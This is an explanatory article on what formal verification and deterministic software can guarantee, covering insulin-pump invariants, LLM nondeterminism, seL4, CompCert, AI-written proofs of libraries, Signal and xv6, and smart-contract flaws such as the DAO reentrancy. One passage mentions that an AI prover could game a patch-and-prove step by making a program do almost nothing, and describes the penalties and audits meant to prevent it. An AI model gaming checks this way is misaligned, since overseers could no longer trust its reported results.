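# What deterministic and formally verified software can guarantee, and where its guarantees end

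## What it means for software to guarantee something

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written requirement for every input and internal state the proof covers. Most software has no such proof. Its developers test it on a selection of inputs, fix the faults they find and release it. Learned models, which include neural networks such as the large language models behind chatbots, are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters and much less from rules a programmer wrote. Parameters are numbers that a training procedure fits to data. People speak of guarantees for all these kinds of software, but they may mean that a program repeats its behaviour exactly, that it has passed its tests, that it seldom fails, or that a particular failure cannot happen.

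### One rule for an insulin pump

An insulin pump is a small wearable device that gives a person with diabetes a slow background flow of insulin and larger single doses around meals. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low, and too little lets it rise. Suppose a manufacturer requires that the pump never deliver more than 10 units in an hour. The number is only an illustration, but this kind of rule is common. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, a study of computer-controlled drug infusion, notes that programmable pumps in clinical use routinely have software limits on maximum dose and infusion rate.

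Before anyone can prove anything about the rule, someone has to define "an hour." If it means a clock hour, the pump may deliver 10 units at 1:59 and another 10 at 2:01, which is 20 units in two minutes without breaking the rule. A better version applies the limit to a sliding 60-minute window. If D(t) is the total insulin delivered up to minute t, then D(t) − D(t − 60) must never exceed 10. A precise statement like this of what a program must or must not do is called a specification.

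The sliding-window rule is a safety property, meaning a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every dose the wearer requests arrives at some point. Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the two notions their standard formal definitions in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states (a program that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set.

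A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, once the pump has delivered 10.1 units within 60 minutes, it has broken the requirement whatever it does next. A property is a liveness property if some continuation could still satisfy it, whatever has happened so far. A dose that has not come after three hours may still come in the fourth. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, as they define the term, is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. The two kinds also require different proofs. Proving a safety property involves finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. The next section constructs one for the pump.

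A pump whose motor never turns satisfies the 10-unit rule because D(t) stays at zero, but the patient gets no insulin. Real pumps have also wrongly stopped delivery. In November 2026 Tandem Diabetes recalled certain Tandem Mobi pumps because they could raise an alarm for a blocked tube when there was no blockage, then suspend delivery until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. The company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28, according to Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps Over False Occlusion Alarms* (2026). An earlier fault in the same model also stopped delivery. The trade publication MedTech Dive attributed it to the pump wrongly detecting a motor problem, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed four serious injuries by November 4, 2025. Stopping delivery cannot break an upper limit on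 insulin, so a proof of the 10-unit rule would not have excluded either fault.

Adding the liveness property is not enough, because "eventually" sets no time limit and would allow a dose to arrive a week late. The patient needs a requested dose to arrive by a deadline, say within five minutes, unless it would exceed the limit. A deadline is technically a safety property, because a missed one can be detected at a definite moment. The newsletter Computer Things classifies requirements such as answering a request within 100 milliseconds as safety properties for this reason. The term "safety property" is therefore narrower than "safe". It describes the logical form of a requirement, and a list of safety properties can still leave out what the patient needs most.

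### What a proof rests on

Researchers often write proofs about programs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks every step. Even a fully checked proof relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to apply but that the proof does not cover. For the pump, it would include the specification, the proof checker, the compiler that translates the program into machine code, the processor that runs it, the clock that measures the hour, and the motor that turns a command for one unit into one unit of insulin.

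In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to verify PocketFlow, a small framework that turns a language model's output into actions. Their trusted base consists of the policy that says which effects are allowed, the relations that tie their abstract model to the running system, the assumption that every outside effect passes through the interface they modelled, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and a short piece of code that hands over the language model's chosen actions. It does not include the language model itself, because the proof covers every action that the interface can express.

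In the pump, the same arrangement could have a learned model read the glucose sensor and propose doses. Conventional software between the model and the motor, called an enforcement layer, could block any dose that would take the 60-minute total above 10 units. A fallback controller goes further by taking over when the complex controller is about to leave the safe region. A similar measure proposed in the blood-pressure study is an automatic switch to a fixed infusion rate within set limits, with loud alarms to alert the staff. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that place similar limits on money, holding assets and moving them only by their own rules.

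### Deterministic, predictable, correct and proved

A program is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its input and starting state are the same, but that output may be wrong every time. The FDA's recall notice *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* describes an insulin app that ignored a decimal point if it was the first character typed. A user who entered ".2" for 0.2 units saw 2 units on the screen, and ".20" could become 20. Unless the user noticed before confirming, the pump would deliver 10 to 100 times the intended dose. The company reported two injuries and no deaths, and it released a corrected version in December 2023. In May 2025 it told users of its iOS app about a similar fault. According to the FDA record, the app did not recognise a comma as a decimal separator under certain regional settings, so 0.1 unit could become 1.

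Neither fault involved chance. The 10-unit rule would have stopped the 20-unit dose and let through the 2 units that should have been 0.2.

A system is predictable to the extent that somebody can say in advance what it will do. A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic algorithm, but its designers intend its output to look random, so a person watching the numbers has little hope of predicting the next one. Conversely, a pump that waits a random few seconds between small pulses is not deterministic, yet its wearer can predict the hourly total quite well.

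A program is correct if every run it can produce meets the specification, whether or not anyone knows it. It is proved correct if somebody has derived this from stated assumptions and others, or a machine, can check the derivation. Many correct programs have no proof. A program also doesn't have to be deterministic to be proved correct. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, it may have many possible runs from one starting point, as long as all of them satisfy the property. For example, one could prove that the pump with the random pauses stays within its limit.

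Software is correct only relative to the specification somebody chose. It is sensible to require that a pump deliver exactly the amount the user confirms on the screen. The faulty Omnipod app may well have met that requirement, even though a person who typed ".2" and pressed confirm would have received 2 units.

### Why a language model's answer can change at temperature zero

Language models have a reputation for being random, partly because of a design choice. A model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.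 The top token has a probability of 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.869 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, that probability approaches 1, and software that offers "temperature zero" usually picks the token with the highest score.

At temperatures above zero, the program draws each token with a pseudo-random number generator. The draws repeat if the generator's starting state, the model, the context and the arithmetic all stay the same. At temperature zero the program makes no random draw, but commercial services still return different answers to the same question.

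*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. According to the paper, the computation a language model performs to generate text normally contains no step that depends on which of a graphics processor's parallel cores finishes first, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times gives identical bits. This contradicts a common explanation of the variation, that the cores add numbers in an unpredictable order because they finish in one.

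The size of the batch, however, does change. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests determines how its low-level routines split up their sums. When traffic rises or falls, the order of additions changes, which changes the last digits of the scores. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts can differ from that point on. The server as a whole is deterministic given all the requests it receives, but a single user supplies only one of them and cannot see or control the rest.

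To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

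Later measurements fit this account. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. When they ran the text alone again, nothing changed. These rare changes add up over a long answer, and on a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated solutions differed somewhere between the two conditions. Extra training to widen the gap between the leading tokens' scores reduced this only to 38.1%, with some loss of accuracy.

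Exact repetition is thus possible, but it slows the software down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. In sets of 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode's average slowdown was about 34%. It also works above temperature zero if the user supplies a seed. Its developers rightly recommend it mainly for debugging and reproducibility, since it lets an engineer replay a failure and look for the cause.

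A language model in deterministic mode that recommends 12 units for a certain patient record will recommend 12 units for that record every time, even if the recommendation is wrong. A slightly reworded record is a new input, and the earlier repetitions are no evidence of what the model will recommend for it. Hydari and Iqbal stress that models that act through tools can also vary in their results because databases, web pages and clocks change between runs, even when the token choices follow a fixed rule.

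### Three grades of evidence

Suppose the manufacturer's engineers test whether the pump stays within its 10-unit limit by running 200 difficult sequences of button presses and sensor readings, and they find no breach. They then know that the pump stayed within the limit on those 200 sequences. What they can infer about other sequences depends on how well they chose the tests. The SGLang trials provide the same kind of evidence, as does most red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

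Alternatively, the engineers could define a distribution of ordinary days of use and simulate days drawn from it at random. If 3,000 independent simulated days pass without a breach, they can say with 95% confidence that the pump breaks the rule on fewer than about one day in 1,000. That figure also applies to untested days, but only if they come from the same distribution. The distribution may not include patients with unusual habits or somebody trying to cause an overdose.

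A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody would think to try and inputs that an attacker selects. For example, Moon and Varshney's result for PocketFlow holds for any sequence of actions that a model can express through the interface, however the model chose them. Moon and Varshney call the three grades empirical, distributional and universal, ordered by the range of situations each covers. This ordering is sound when all three concern the same requirement and the same inputs. A proof can still miss a fault that lies outside its stated set. A proof about the Omnipod dose calculator that began after the app had converted keystrokes into a number would have covered every number but missed the fault with ".2".

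When a program has few enough possible inputs, testing them all can prove it correct. A keypad with ten digits and a decimal point allows 16,104 different entries of one to four keystrokes. If the displayed dose depends only on the keystrokes, a computer can test every entry in moments, and if all the tests pass, the display is correct for any entry of up to four keystrokes. Each further keystroke multiplies the count by about eleven, and a sensor that reports a new glucose value every few minutes soon has more possible sequences of readings than any computer could test.

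## How a program is proved correct, and how much software can be proved

### The pump proof

Suppose the insulin pump gives whole units, and its program keeps a list of the doses from the last 60 minutes. A variable named "delivered" holds the total of the list. When a request for d units arrives, the program checks whether delivered + d is at most 10. If it is, the program delivers d units, puts the dose on the list and adds d to delivered. Otherwise it does nothing. When a dose on the list becomes 60 minutes old, the program deletes it and subtracts its amount from delivered.

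To prove that the patient never receives more than 10 units in 60 minutes, an engineer needs an invariant. One that works has two parts:

1. The list contains exactly the doses the patient received in the last 60 minutes, and delivered is their total.
2. Delivered is at most 10.

In a new pump the list is empty and delivered is 0, so both parts hold. Now suppose they hold and a request arrives. If the program refuses it, nothing changes. If the program accepts, the patient receives d units, the list gains that dose and the total grows by d, so part 1 still holds. Part 2 holds because the program has just checked that delivered + d is at most 10. When an old dose expires, it leaves both the list and the total, so part 1 still holds, and part 2 holds because the total has only decreased. The pump reaches every state by starting up and taking some number of these steps, so the invariant always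 holds. This is a proof by induction.

The proof assumes ordinary integers, which have no largest member. A small processor may store each number in 8 bits, which allows only the values 0 to 255. When a sum exceeds 255, the processor subtracts 256 and continues. Suppose delivered is 8 and a fault elsewhere in the software requests 250 units. This could easily happen, because an 8-bit processor stores −6 and 250 as the same bits. The true sum is 258, but the processor computes 2. Since 2 is at most 10, the check passes and the pump delivers 250 units.

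Delivered now holds 2, so part 2 of the invariant is still true, but part 1 is false because the patient has received 258 units. An engineer who had written down only part 2 could have given a valid proof of it for the faulty program.

Testing might miss this fault. There are 11 permitted values of delivered (0 to 10) and 256 possible requests, which makes 2,816 combinations, and the faulty check wrongly accepts 55 of them. A program that tried combinations at random would soon find one. With 32-bit numbers, the check still wrongly accepts 55 combinations, but out of about 47 billion, or one in 859 million, so random testing would be much less likely to find one.

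The repair is to compare d with the amount still allowed, 10 − delivered, and deliver the dose if d is no larger. By part 2, delivered is between 0 and 10, so 10 − delivered is also between 0 and 10 and the processor computes it correctly. If d is no larger than that, the true sum of delivered and d is at most 10, which is below 256, so the processor computes the sum correctly too. The subtraction for an expired dose can't go below zero, because by part 1 that dose is included in the total. Both parts of the invariant therefore hold in 8-bit arithmetic. In the example above, 10 − 8 is 2, so the pump refuses the 250 units.

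The repaired check is safe only while the invariant holds. If delivered held 11, the processor would compute 10 − 11 as 255 and accept any request. The proof must therefore rule out every other way of changing the value of delivered, such as a fault in the screen software that writes to the wrong place in memory. A proof about insulin depends on proving that the program never makes such memory errors, which is a less ambitious goal.

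### From a specification to running code

A real pump's software contains far too many functions to cover in one argument, so engineers give each function a contract. The contract consists of a precondition, which must be true when another part of the program calls the function, and a postcondition, which must be true when the function finishes. For the repaired dose function, the precondition is the two-part invariant, and the postcondition is that the invariant still holds and that the patient has received either d units or nothing. Once engineers have proved that the function meets this contract, they can use the contract in a proof about the screen software without looking inside the function, as long as they show that the precondition holds at every call.

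*signal shot pre launch*, a presentation of a plan to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal, includes a real theorem of this form. An AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, provided that the data is smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte). The theorem covers every compression level, but it would also be true if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. The converted library also passed zlib's tests, which such a program would fail. A stronger theorem can specify the format of the compressed data. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to prove that the zlib code in the Linux kernel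 conforms to the published definition of the format.

Some tools prove the routine parts automatically. Dafny, the language in which Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, passes logical conditions to solvers, programs that search for a proof or a counterexample. When the solver fails, the user has to help, for example by supplying a loop invariant. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) calls this a barrier to wider use, because most software developers have never learned the logic involved.

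To specify a whole system, engineers often write a second, much simpler program and prove that the real one refines it, meaning that the simple program allows everything the real one can do. For an insulin pump, the simple program could keep an unlimited list of every dose and add up the recent ones whenever it needs the total, while the real program has a short list and an 8-bit counter. The engineers define which states of the two programs correspond and prove that the programs start in corresponding states. They then prove that whenever the real program takes a step, the simple one can take a matching step, or stay as it is, so that their states still correspond. Any limit on insulin that holds for the simple program then holds for the real one.

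Refinements can form a chain from an abstract description through a detailed design and source code to machine code. Safety properties proved for the abstract description then also hold for the machine code, but liveness properties may not. For example, if the description allows a pump to refuse any request, a pump that refuses every request is a valid refinement of it.

### Why a short checker is enough for a long proof

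Proofs about real programs run to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines, and nobody reads them in full. A proof assistant contains a small checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of logical rules. Finding the steps may take years or a vast number of failed attempts, but checking them is mechanical, and the result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote them. A bug in the parts of the proof assistant that search for proofs may waste time, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid step.

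Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that writing proofs is one of the best applications for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The projects of 2026 support this. But the checker only establishes that the proof proves the theorem. It would have accepted a proof that the faulty program satisfies part 2 of the pump's invariant.

### seL4 and CompCert

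The best-known proof about a working operating system concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the machine and keeps the other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues published the first proof in 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof took about 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of C. Writing the kernel took roughly two person-years, and verifying it took about twenty.

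The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel is a refinement proof, which shows that the C code can do only what an abstract specification allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes, never follows an invalid pointer and never writes past the end of a buffer. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later proofs showed that a program can't read or change data it has no right to, and that the compiled machine code matches the C. The developers had designed seL4 with the proof in mind, which made it easier to verify than an existing kernel would have been.

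CompCert is a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, verified in the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq). Its main theorem is that if CompCert produces machine code for a program, that code does only what the C program permits. The theorem doesn't apply to programs that break C's rules, for example by reading outside an array, because C allows anything to happen in that case. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to the Dafny paper.

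Random testing later gave independent evidence that this effort had been worthwhile. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two disagreed, at least one compiler had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in widely used compilers. Some crashed the compiler, and others made it silently produce wrong code.

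In CompCert they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. They found no wrong code produced by the verified middle of the compiler, where the other compilers had many of their bugs. After the developers fixed the errors elsewhere, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no further wrong code. The comparison can't show that CompCert has no faults, but proved and unproved programs that do the same job are rarely put through the same test.

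### Turning crash tests into theorems

For years, proofs like seL4's took too much work to be practical for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem published the largest attempt so far to change that. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project used existing tests instead of writing specifications, which is slow.

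The tests were fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watch for a crash. A Google service called OSS-Fuzz runs them continuously on open-source libraries. Each test has a harness, a short program that passes the input to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project converted a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V, an openly published processor design. It adds checks that turn a memory error into a visible crash.
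2. Software combines this program with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. No person writes any part of the theorem by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, the software generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

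Claude could have made the fourth step trivial by changing the program to do almost nothing. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for an audit.

The theorem guarantees that the program finishes normally, with no endless loop, memory error or failed internal check. It holds for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places the program in memory. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could replace the proof. Some harnesses also check results, such as whether decompressing compressed data returns the original, and for those the theorem includes that check.

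The project covered 239 entry points, each with its own harness. According to OpenNET, the proofs came to about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The project found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Lim and colleagues note that some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzz testing is unlikely to reach.

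EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks. The proofs assume that the program has a fixed memory budget and a single thread, so it runs one sequence of instructions at a time. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of targets it could not prove. Lim and colleagues think models must use fewer tokens to write proofs, among other savings, before verification can become as routine as fuzz testing.

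They also make a more serious criticism of the theorems themselves. They built a small example library that lets a program open a stream of data, read it in pieces and close it. The read function should compare the requested length with the amount of data remaining, but it uses the total instead. If a stream holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. The pump would have the same fault if it compared each dose with 10 and ignored what it had already delivered. The example's harness reads only once, so the theorem about it is true and the proof is valid, but any program that reads twice can trigger the fault.

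Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries to see how much real harnesses leave out. On average, a harness called 22.1% of the functions that its library offers to other programs. The figure was 58% for zlib, 6.5% for cJSON (which reads a common data format), and 100% for two smaller libraries. The measure counts only functions the harness calls directly, so it misses those that the library calls internally. Even so, it would be misleading to say that Claude verified the library for most of the 29.

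Their remedy is a harness that turns its input into an arbitrary sequence of permitted calls, so that a proof about the harness covers every program that uses the library correctly. Their harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average, and running them as ordinary tests revealed new bugs. They have released the harnesses as challenges for others to prove. The proofs will be harder because the library's state now persists over any number of calls, so each proof will need an invariant, as the pump did. In the example library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the data.

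The choice of processor is another limit. Most people run these libraries on Intel-compatible (x86) or ARM processors and with a different version of the standard C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that a routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simple library that Anthropic's project used on RISC-V, and 316 in the version that the common library selected on an x86 processor. A program built with the common library also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code starts.

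Zellic and V12, two companies that collaborate on software security, began work on x86 in mid-September 2026. By the end of October they had a proof in Lean that covered a run of a small x86 program from launch to exit. The proof assumes one specific processor model and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It doesn't rule out the program crashing or getting stuck before its main part begins. The result is narrow, but Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

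### Signal's library and a whole operating system kernel

A proof that a program never crashes does not show that it does its job. With AlphaProof Code, which it announced on November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind aimed to prove something harder, that Signal's encryption library, libsignal, protects messages. Cryptographers had long studied the design of encryption protocols like Signal's, but a coding error can make a program insecure even when its design is sound.

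*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI agent, guided by people, wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then worked on the proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification. The proofs concern machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. They cover the handshake, in which two people's devices agree on a first secret key, and the ratchet, which keeps replacing that key as the devices exchange messages.

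The proved properties include authentication (each party is talking to the intended person), forward secrecy (somebody who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (the conversation can become private again after a theft, once the devices have exchanged fresh keys). Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation of a cryptographic protocol.

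The proof code runs to about 6.5 million lines. (The summary attached to DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million".) The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a German news article, reports that the process took four weeks and that about 1% of the code base needed human review. As a test, DeepMind reintroduced two bugs that Signal had already fixed into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is useful evidence about the specifications, since one too weak to protect messages might have let the old bugs through.

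The proof covers only part of what a Signal user depends on. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that it concerns a small program built around the functions for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the Android and iOS apps, and key generation among the omissions. The proof also excludes side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from physical traces such as the time a computation takes. The agents found no new flaws in the code they covered.

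Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified the whole kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Several processor cores can run its code at once, and a power cut can interrupt it at any moment. Their proof is about the 8,725 RISC-V instructions that the compiler produced. With help from Claude, they completed the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long, in 102 days, including the time spent building their proof framework.

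One theorem about an operating system states that if the user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. Proving this required showing that the kernel correctly manages memory, the disk, interrupts and switching between programs, whatever order events occur in. The theorem also covers power cuts, so a file saved before one must still be readable after the restart. If the user overwrites the program that reads commands, the output may be anything, but the kernel still protects its own data.

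The theorem is a safety property, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out, so they also ran the system in an emulator, where it printed the words. They have not proved that every program keeps making progress, or that one program can't learn another's secrets. The theorem also depends on their model of how the cores share memory, so it would not cover a chip that reorders writes more freely than the model allows.

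Work on the proof revealed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel. It also revealed a bug in the formal description of the RISC-V processor, which is part of the trusted base.

### What became cheap and what did not

| Work | Program | Lines of proof | Time | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | about 20 person-years | Klein and colleagues |
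| Crash tests (2026) | 239 test programs | about 180 million | a few weeks | OpenNET, EconoTimes |
| Signal (2026) | small program built on libsignal | about 6.5 million | four weeks | Chaudhuri and colleagues, Schock |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | about 1.6 million | 102 days | Kaashoek and Zeldovich |

The two kernels give the fairest comparison because they are similar in size. The xv6 paper has two authors. If both had worked on nothing else for 102 days, that would be about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The theorems differ, though, and seL4's figure includes years of work on tools. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel would take about six person-years with those tools already built. The xv6 figure is still about a tenth of that, leaving aside the cost of running the models.

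Smaller projects also report large savings. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and verified, estimates that the cost of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. Progress is slower elsewhere. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that it took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days to prove 22 functions of a compression library free of invalid memory accesses.

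The agents' proofs are also much longer. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of source code, whereas seL4's has 23. Part of the difference comes from working with machine code and several cores. The length is less of a problem than it once would have been, because agents write the proof and a checker verifies it.

People still did much of the work on specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. In the liblzma project, agents could propose changes to a function's contract, but humans decided whether to accept them. The Signal proof relies on 26,000 trusted lines, three times as many as in seL4's entire C code. People only have to read some of these lines once, as Leip notes, because the same description of a processor can be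 used for many programs. Each new program still needs its own theorem, and someone has to judge whether that theorem is the right one.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about a popular shortcut. An Anthropic engineer had reported that Claude, after a couple of short prompts, expressed one of the company's software kits in Lean and produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, accept that the bugs were real but object to the conclusion that the software is now correct, because the proofs concern a model of the code, and Claude wrote that model. If the model leaves out a behaviour of the real program, the proof does not cover it. The proofs about machine code avoid this gap, but they still depend on a description of the processor and on the chosen theorem.

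Agents can also help write specifications, as they did for Signal and for the broader harnesses of Lim and colleagues. A person then has to review whether the specification matches what people want, which no checker can do. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports a routine for deriving cryptographic keys that had parts in the wrong order and still passed every proof. Because a person has to do this review, the size of a specification limits what people can responsibly verify. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet connections, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and a harness covering them would be too large to review properly.

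## Smart contracts: rules that execute without discretion

Smart contracts look like good candidates for formal verification. Most are far shorter than an operating system, and their users can state much of what they want as arithmetic about balances. They also hold money on public networks, where anyone can attack them, so the record of which rules held and which failed is unusually full.

A blockchain is a record of transactions, with copies kept by many independent computers called nodes. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, the record contains programs as well as balances, and no single company runs them for everyone else.

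### From a signature to a new balance

Suppose a contract holds deposits of some token, and its records show that a user named Ana has deposited 40. A withdrawal takes five steps:

1. Ana's wallet software writes a transaction that names the contract, the function to run and the amount. It adds a serial number, so that nobody can submit the same transaction twice, and signs the whole with her private key, a secret number. Any later change would make the signature invalid.
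2. Nodes check the signature against Ana's address, a public number derived from her key, and discard the transaction if the two do not match.
3. One node puts the transaction into a block, which is an ordered batch of transactions, and sends the block to the others.
4. Every node runs the contract's code. The nodes start from the same records and follow the same order, and the code is deterministic, so they all compute the same new records. The block includes a short fingerprint of the expected result, and a node rejects the block if its own result differs.
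5. If every check in the code passes, the new balances take effect. If one fails, the transaction reverts, which means that the nodes undo everything it did. Ana still pays a fee.

*SoK* (Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on contracts, includes a simple withdrawal function. The function checks that the requested amount is more than zero and no more than the sender's recorded balance, then subtracts it from that balance. If Ana has a balance of 40 and asks for 50, the second check fails and the transaction reverts. Without that check, older versions of Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, would have computed 40 − 50 as a number close to 2²⁵⁶. This is the same wraparound that defeated the pump's 8-bit check. Since version 0.8.0, Solidity reverts the transaction instead.

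The fee grows with the number of instructions the nodes execute, and a transaction reverts once it reaches the limit its sender set, so even an endless loop stops.

### Rules that hold without anyone's cooperation

A bank forbids withdrawals without the customer's authority, but some of its employees and computers have the power to make them anyway. If a smart contract's only function for paying out money checks for the customer's signature, nobody has that power. A thief has to obtain the customer's key, break the cryptography behind the signature or find a fault in the code.

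A contract can enforce a cap on minting (creating new tokens) just as well. Before creating n tokens, it checks that the current total plus n is within the cap, and reverts the transaction if it is not. The proof that the total never exceeds the cap is the same as the proof for the insulin pump, with tokens in place of insulin. Both rules depend only on signatures, balances and totals, which the blockchain itself holds.

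The check has to cover every way to create tokens. Many tokens exist on several blockchains connected by a bridge, which locks tokens on one chain and issues matching ones on another. White reports in *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million* that an attacker exploited a gaming project's bridge to mint around 10 quadrillion of the project's tokens, and that their price collapsed.

Reverting also makes flash loans possible, which no bank could offer. A contract lends a large sum without security, on condition that the borrower repays it within the same transaction. If the repayment check fails, the whole transaction reverts, including the loan. This protects the lender, but it also lets anyone control a large sum for the length of one transaction, and other contracts have to withstand that. At one project, Beanstalk, token holders could vote on what to do with its funds. Beyer (2026), in *The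 Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, records a loss of $181 million there in April 2022, after an attacker used a flash loan to get the votes.

### The DAO, and code that nobody can correct

The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a contract on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016 it collected about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. On June 17 an attacker began withdrawing far more than their share and took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million at the time.

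The withdrawal code paid the member before reducing their balance. Paying another contract runs that contract's code, and the attacker's code requested another withdrawal before the balance was reduced. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy, and reducing the balance before paying prevents it. The pump would have the same flaw if it ran its motor before adding the dose to its total and accepted a new request in between.

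Under the DAO's published terms, the code took precedence over any description of it. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an anonymous letter that this made the withdrawal legitimate. Every node had executed the code correctly, but the programmers had written a slightly different rule from the one members expected, which was that nobody could take out more than their share.

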